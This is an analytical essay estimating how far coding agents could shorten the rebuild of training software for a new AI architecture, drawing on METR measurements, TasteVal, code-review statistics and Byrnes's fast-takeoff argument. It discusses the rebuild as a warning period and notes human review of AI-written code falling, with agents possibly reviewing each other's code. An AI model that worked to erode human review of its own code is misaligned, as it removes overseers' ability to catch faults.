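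ErnestScribbler (2026), an independent analyst, tested how much this uncertainty matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. The trend could still be misleading if METR used stronger experts on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

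The same proportional increase in human task time doesn't always represent the same progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

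The most relevant evidence may exist only inside the labs. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Speeding up a training script

METR also has a test that closely resembles the work of improving training code. It is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Contestants can change the kernels, the update rule, the data loading or the model itself, and the training time reflects the combined effect.

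METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, using a version of the contest called the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR judged the model to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mostly because it did well in the speedrun. METR also relied on information from Anthropic, which could edit the published summary. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

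METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the second METR test, a pilot study in which people worked with agents. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, reaching it 1.8 times as fast.

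The comparison is useful because both groups had an AI model and the same task. It measures the gain from a newer model, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But the fine-tuning script already works and is much smaller than the training system for a new architecture.

An agent can also run experiments in a loop without a person. It changes the training script, trains a small model for a few minutes, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats. This works like the kernel loop, but the measurements are much noisier. Suppose identical runs vary by 1% in how long they take to reach the target loss, and the agent wants to confirm an improvement of 0.5%. For the difference to be twice its standard error, it needs this many runs of each version:

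n = 2 × (1% / 0.25%)² = 32

An agent with limited time may do too few runs. Even with enough runs, it will sometimes keep a change that has no effect. If it tries 100 such changes and keeps every one that looks better by at least two standard errors, about two will pass by chance.

Results from small models can also be misleading. An agent that ran only small experiments would have approved MiniMax's mostly linear attention. Speeding up code without changing its mathematics is safer, because the agent can check that the new gradients match the old ones.

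### Preparing the data

Feeding text to a new architecture may take little new code or a lot. The running memory needs only a signal to empty its table at each document boundary. Larger changes affect the data's format, its order, or the kind of data the model learns from.

A model that reads raw bytes, for example, does not need a tokenizer. Ordinary English has about four bytes per token, so the same text becomes a sequence about four times as long, and engineers have to choose new sequence lengths and batch sizes.

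The order of the text matters if the running memory is to learn from books too long for one training step. The chips have to keep the memory table from one step to the next, and the pipeline has to send the next pages of the book to the same chips. Most pipelines shuffle pieces of text instead. Checkpoints would also have to include the tables, or a restart in the middle of a book would wipe the model's memory.

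An architecture that learns by acting needs a new kind of data. The pipeline might have to record what the model observed, what it did and what happened next, and run thousands of simulators alongside the training job to generate more of this data. A coding agent could write much of this code, but someone has to decide what the simulators should contain.

Much of the work suits agents because the correct output is known exactly. An agent can number the tokens in 1,000 test documents, send them through the pipeline, and confirm that each token arrives once, in the right order, with a reset at every document boundary. The agent can then stop the pipeline at random moments and check that it resumes at the next token.

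The last test matters because a 60-day run with a failure every 4.4 hours restarts about 330 times. If the pipeline went back to the beginning of the data each time, the model would train repeatedly on the same few hours' worth of text. It would memorise that text, making the training loss look better than it should. Only a test on text outside the training data would reveal the problem.

Companies have described agents doing several parts of this work. Meta uses its KernelEvolve agents to write preprocessing operators for its own chips. The Rundown AI relays Anthropic's account of Claude diagnosing a broken pipeline, repairing and testing it, and then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The account doesn't specify whether the pipeline carried training data. These examples show that agents can repair or extend a pipeline, but they don't establish how often agents succeed or how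 long they would take to build a complete new one.

Choosing the data is harder to automate than moving it. Engineers have tuned their text filters and mixtures on transformers, and a model with a small fixed memory might learn better from a different mixture. To find out, a lab has to train small models on each candidate mixture and compare them. The differences may be as small as those in the speedrun, so the lab needs many runs to detect them. The best mixture for a small model also may not be the best for a large one.

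## From faster coding to a shorter schedule

The length of a rebuild depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Faster coding shortens the schedule only where coding lies on that path. A rebuild also involves a lot of waiting. For example, choosing a data mixture takes many small training runs, and an agent that writes the code for them in minutes still has to wait for the results.

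### A 24-month example

Take a rebuild whose critical path lasts 24 months: 14 months of coding, 6 of experiments and 4 for the main training run. These figures are assumptions, and so are the speed-ups. If agents make the coding 10 times faster and the experiments 1.5 times faster, the rebuild takes:

14/10 + 6/1.5 + 4 = 1.4 + 4 + 4 = 9.4 months

Even if the coding took no time, the rebuild would still take 8 months. Most of the saving comes from the first few multiples of coding speed. Making the coding 3.5 times faster is enough to bring the total down to a year, while going from 10 times faster to instant saves only another 1.4 months.

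The result depends heavily on how the 24 months divide. The table keeps experiments 1.5 times faster throughout.

| Coding, experiments, main run (months) | Coding 3 times faster | Coding 10 times faster | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 3, 3 | 11.0 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 14, 6, 4 | 12.7 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| 8, 10, 6 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 12.7 |

The first row applies to a design close to one that already works, where the open questions are mostly about software. The last row applies to a design that might fail at scale, as MiniMax's mostly linear attention did. In that case the rebuild takes at least a year, however fast the coding is.

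Fourteen months of sequential coding may be too high an estimate for a large lab. A single kernel took two to six months when people wrote the code, and different engineers can work on kernels, training code and data pipelines at the same time. If the critical path includes 6 months of coding instead of 14, the rebuild takes 16 months without agents and 8.6 with them. The rebuild time with agents is almost the same as in the 14-month case, but the saving is much smaller.

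The critical path can also move. Suppose the lab must wait 10 months for a new cluster of chips, which it needs for the main run. Without agents, the wait doesn't delay the rebuild, because coding and experiments take 20 months. With agents, they take only 5.4 months, so the lab has to wait for the cluster and the rebuild takes 14 months rather than 9.4.

### How much faster the coding phase gets

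Agents have made some individual jobs far more than 10 times faster, such as Anthropic's three-day bring-up of prompt processing on AMD chips. Those speedups don't necessarily extend to the whole coding phase, which also includes specifying the work, reviewing it and joining the pieces together. OpenAI's agents still need human help with more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

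Direct measurements of the time AI saves are poor. In a randomised experiment in early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but its newer experiment gives only very weak evidence of how much faster (METR, 2026). METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

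Researchers have better data on how much code people produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered them to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, or accepted code changes, per developer. The company bought AI tools without limits on use, and output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with practice. The extra changes were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

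The gain was concentrated in newer repositories and barely present in old ones. This matters for a rebuild because new kernels are new code, but the training framework they have to fit into is usually old. The effect on code review also matters. The number of changes each reviewer handled about doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

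He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is reassuring for ordinary business software. It is less reassuring for training code, because a fault there can leave the loss curve looking normal, and developers won't reverse a change they don't know is wrong.

Human review is also becoming less common in AI research software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI repositories. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. The typical rate for changes with such traces was about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among the contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024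 to below 30%.

Suppose people spend a quarter of the coding phase on review and integration, and continue at their old pace while agents do the rest 10 times faster. The 14 months then become:

14 × (0.25 + 0.75/10) ≈ 4.6 months

That makes the phase only about 3 times faster, and the whole rebuild takes 12.6 months. The lab could save those three months or so by letting agents review one another's code. It would then rely almost entirely on its tests to catch silent faults before the main run, when a mistake might waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips.

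### From more code to more research

Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much faster that makes the research itself. Kwa starts with a standard economic model in which research output, Y, depends on the amount of code, C, and the amount of everything else, N:

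Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here β is the share of researchers' time spent on coding before AI, which Kwa assumes is half. If researchers produce eight times as much code and nothing else changes, their overall output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, the same as if they worked 2.8 times as fast at everything.

Amdahl's law gives a lower answer. If coding is half of the work and becomes eight times faster, the whole becomes only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8, times faster. The law applies when each unit of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. In Kwa's model, researchers can substitute faster work for slower work, for example by trying five versions of an idea instead of thinking harder about one.

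Kwa argues that fixed proportions cannot describe Anthropic. If coding took no time, researchers could spend all their time on the other half of the work and do twice as much of it. With fixed proportions they would then need only twice as much code, but they wrote eight times as much, so the extra code must have been worth something to them. Kwa also tried a wide range of assumptions about substitution, and nearly all of them gave an answer close to 2.8.

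The weak point is whether the extra code was worth much. Kwa lists three ways it might not have been:

- AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers' changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4.
- Cheap code invites projects that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks.
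- People may write more code because working with agents is fun.

Kwa thinks the first of these explains only part of the rise. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times, and AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began. A version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code gives an estimate of 2.3 to 2.7. Also correcting for length lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree.

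Amdahl's law probably describes a rebuild better than Kwa's model does. The architecture largely determines how much code the lab needs, and extra kernels can't replace a training run. Kwa's model fits open-ended research better, including the search for the architecture itself.

Research speed is still not the same as progress, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is roughly:

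(researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With no extra computing power, 2.8 becomes 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. On these assumptions, eight times as much code leads to a little less than twice the progress.

### Whether agents can save experiments

The example assumed that agents make the experiment phase 1.5 times faster. They could do this by choosing better experiments, so the lab needs fewer, or by making each one run faster.

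*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments. Its eight research tasks, such as curating training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, were kept secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The model being tested describes an experiment, a separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) runs it on one H100, and the model reads the results and plans the next one. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of GPU time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and models are compared with the best human attempt on each task.

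The score compares how much computing the best expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

If that speedup carried over to the rebuild, the experiments would take 2.6 months instead of 6, and the whole rebuild would take 8.0 months. At the bottom of the interval, the experiments would take 5.2 months and the whole rebuild 10.6. The assumed speedup of 1.5 therefore looks reasonable, even a bit cautious, for experiments like those in the benchmark.

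Many experiments in a rebuild are unlike TasteVal's tasks, which all fit on one chip and have a clear score that usually takes less than 10 minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts it was compared with could still see their scores, so a fair comparison would give the model a higher multiplier. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, though it was in the expected direction. A team testing a new architecture often doesn't know which measurement will reveal a weakness, and MiniMax's standard tests missed the weakness that mattered.

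The models also did too little to distinguish real improvements from random variation, which would be a problem in a rebuild. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Models have improved much faster at reaching the experts' results quickly than at surpassing them. The computing multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final result has doubled only every 14.6 months. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The better ones combined or modified known methods. This limitation matters more for inventing an architecture than for rebuilding the software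 around it, where most experiments test known remedies.

Faster kernels can also save experiment time directly, without requiring better ideas. Suppose the chips are busy for 4 of the 6 months of experiments, running early software at half the speed it will eventually reach. If agents deliver the tuned version at the start, those 4 months become 2, and the whole phase takes 4 months instead of 6, making it 1.5 times faster.

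Experiments also create new coding work. When an experiment shows that the running memory learns just as well without its clip, somebody has to write a new kernel before the next round. If the design changes five times, an engineer who needs three weeks for each new kernel adds 15 weeks to the schedule, while an agent that needs two days adds 10 days. The 24-month example leaves out this saving because it treats coding and experiments as separate blocks. It also leaves out the chip time that kernel agents take from experiments. That loss should be small for a lab with thousands of GPUs, since even the AVO agent's week of work on attention needed a minimum of only about 168 GPU-hours.

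### Starting before the software is finished

A lab can benefit from a new architecture well before the rebuild is complete. If the new architecture needs only a tenth of the computing for the same result, and its early software runs at 30% of the speed that full tuning would give, the lab still comes out ahead:

10 × 0.3 = 3

It gets three times as much from its chips as it did with the old architecture. In general, the new architecture beats the old one once its early software exceeds a share of tuned speed equal to 1 divided by the efficiency gain. That threshold is 10% for a tenfold gain and 50% for a twofold gain, so a modest improvement needs much more of the rebuild before it is useful.

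Agents can probably reach 30% quickly. In D2K-Bench, all five models wrote kernels that averaged at least half the speed of the experts' kernels, even without guidance. But some tuning is unavoidable. A plain kernel for the running memory reaches only 0.4% of an H100's peak, and if that operation took most of the running time, even a tenfold gain could disappear.

The shorter route changes the schedule considerably. Suppose that 5 of the 14 months of coding are enough to reach 30% of tuned speed, and that the lab only wants to match a transformer that takes 4 months to train. The new model trains in a third of that time, about 1.3 months. The total is 5 + 6 + 1.3 = 12.3 months if people write the code, and 0.5 + 4 + 1.3 = 5.8 months if agents do. Both totals assume that the slower software does not delay the experiments, so the real figures would be somewhat higher.

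Starting the main run before the software is tuned can make it finish later. A run that takes 4 months on tuned software takes 13.3 months at 30% of that speed, so a lab that can't change the software mid-run should wait if it expects to finish tuning within 9 months. Otherwise, it can start at once and switch to the tuned kernels when they arrive. If that happens after 2 months, the run has done work that would take 0.6 months at the tuned speed and needs 3.4 more months, for a total of 5.4 months, compared with 6 if the lab had waited. The engineers would have to check that the new kernels' rounding doesn't disturb the run.

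Anyone counting on the rebuild as a warning period should measure it to the first useful version, which a very efficient architecture could reach long before its software is finished.

### METR's estimate for a whole laboratory

Calculations like these depend on guesses about each part. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, measures the combined effect at a real lab, including the time spent on coding, experiments, training runs and meetings. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

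The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

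When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks 80% is too high because compute for experiments also contributed. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips. After accounting for experiment compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below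 half.

If AI's share applies to the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast using METR's figure for that share, and less than 1.45 times as fast using Tadepalli's. The disagreement matters for a rebuild because a lab can't count on getting more chips for experiments every time its engineers get faster.

Readers cannot check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR, Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help competitors move faster. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on whether experiments will hold back a rebuild, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

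There is still some reason to believe the estimate, because Anthropic's own unpublished figures support it. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said publicly in August that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version of that report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Informed outsiders had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

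Doubling the pace of progress may require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so they have to arrive two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power keeps growing as before, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Because each improvement is harder to find than the last, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times. This is consistent with the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report, though people's estimates of their own productivity with AI have been badly wrong before.

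Cotra takes this as a sign that AI is already very powerful, which may be right. But faster coding may not shorten a rebuild proportionally, since researchers who work 10 times as fast make only twice the progress when experiments and computing power don't keep up.

METR's factor of 1.9 would shorten the 24-month example to 12.6 months, and its wider range of 1.3 to 3 would shorten it to between 8 and 18 months. These figures are only a rough guide, because METR measured a rate of improvement on a mature architecture, while a rebuild is a fixed project. A rebuild also involves more coding than ordinary research, so agents should speed it up more. But a new architecture brings more unclear problems too, and METR's measure covers only well-specified ones.

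The estimates built up from the parts are similar. An optimist can point to coding 10 times faster and experiments 2.3 times faster, which gives a total of 8 months, and can add that TasteVal's multiplier is still doubling every few months. A sceptic can reply that people will still do a quarter of the coding phase at their old pace, and that no one has yet shown that agents can shorten large-scale experiments. On those assumptions, with experiments still taking 6 months, the rebuild takes 14.6 months, which is still more than nine months shorter than without agents.

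### If the new architecture needs little engineering

Byrnes would reject the 24-month example altogether, because he expects the next major advance to be a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex. He thinks such an algorithm would be far more powerful than language models and need far less computing. His main evidence is that the cortex repeats roughly the same structure throughout, has a design that must fit into a small genome, and has learned farming, science and rocketry without any change to that design. He concludes that this kind of algorithm exists and that researchers could find it.

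On this view, most of the work comes before anyone notices the system. Language models became useful early by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Once such a system could reach human level, it would need little further work to pass it. Byrnes estimates that going from a system that looks irrelevant to superintelligence would take between zero and two years. He expects training from scratch to take perhaps a couple of weeks, on so little hardware that tens of thousands of groups could afford it.

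If he is right, coding agents hardly affect the schedule, because there is little left for them to shorten. Mamba's history only partly supports his view. It was released with a fast kernel, but open-source servers took almost two more years to support it fully.

So the dispute turns largely on computing. If a single gaming GPU is enough, as Byrnes guesses, most of the infrastructure in a rebuild is unnecessary, including the code that splits a model over thousands of chips. One commenter on his essay doubts this, on the grounds that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each one corresponds to a parameter stored in one byte, the model occupies 100 trillion bytes. Nvidia's B200, with 180 billion bytes of memory in Meta's version, would hold less than a five-hundredth of it:

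100,000 / 180 ≈ 556 chips

That is only for storing the parameters, and training needs several times more memory. A model of this size would need distributed training code, recovery from chip failures and the rest of the infrastructure described earlier. The commenter admits that treating a connection as a parameter is very rough. Another commenter asks whether an algorithm so different from today's would run well on GPUs. If not, the lab would need new chips as well as new software, and the rebuild could take longer than the one in the example.

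Other critics doubt that a sudden jump is likely. One points out that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, have matched it but not clearly surpassed it, which suggests that scale matters more than the particular design. One reply in the same discussion is that these alternatives may share a limit because they share a general approach, so they reveal little about a fundamentally different one.

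Byrnes also challenges anyone who expects a slow transition to name something that would let a new kind of AI do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. The obvious candidate is computing power for those experiments. It counts for nearly half of progress in Greenblatt's formula and has the same weight as labour in Cotra's calculation. But both were made for language models, which depend on large experiments to improve. If a brain-like algorithm can be tested on one GPU in two weeks, a small team could run hundreds of experiments in a few months, and computing power would mostly stop being a bottleneck.

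Organisations can also be slow. Byrnes estimates that the remaining research will take up to 30 person-years, which 30 people could finish in a year only if they could divide the work. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its engineers' output, even though it gave them unlimited AI tools. A small group that had worked with agents from the start would not need that time to adjust.

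Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain ordinary research aids, comparable to PyTorch or a search engine, looks weaker now than it did in 2025, because METR estimates that AI accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's progress. The absence of any invented component in TasteVal fits his view better. Models that cannot yet invent a new architecture could still build most of the software for one that people invent.
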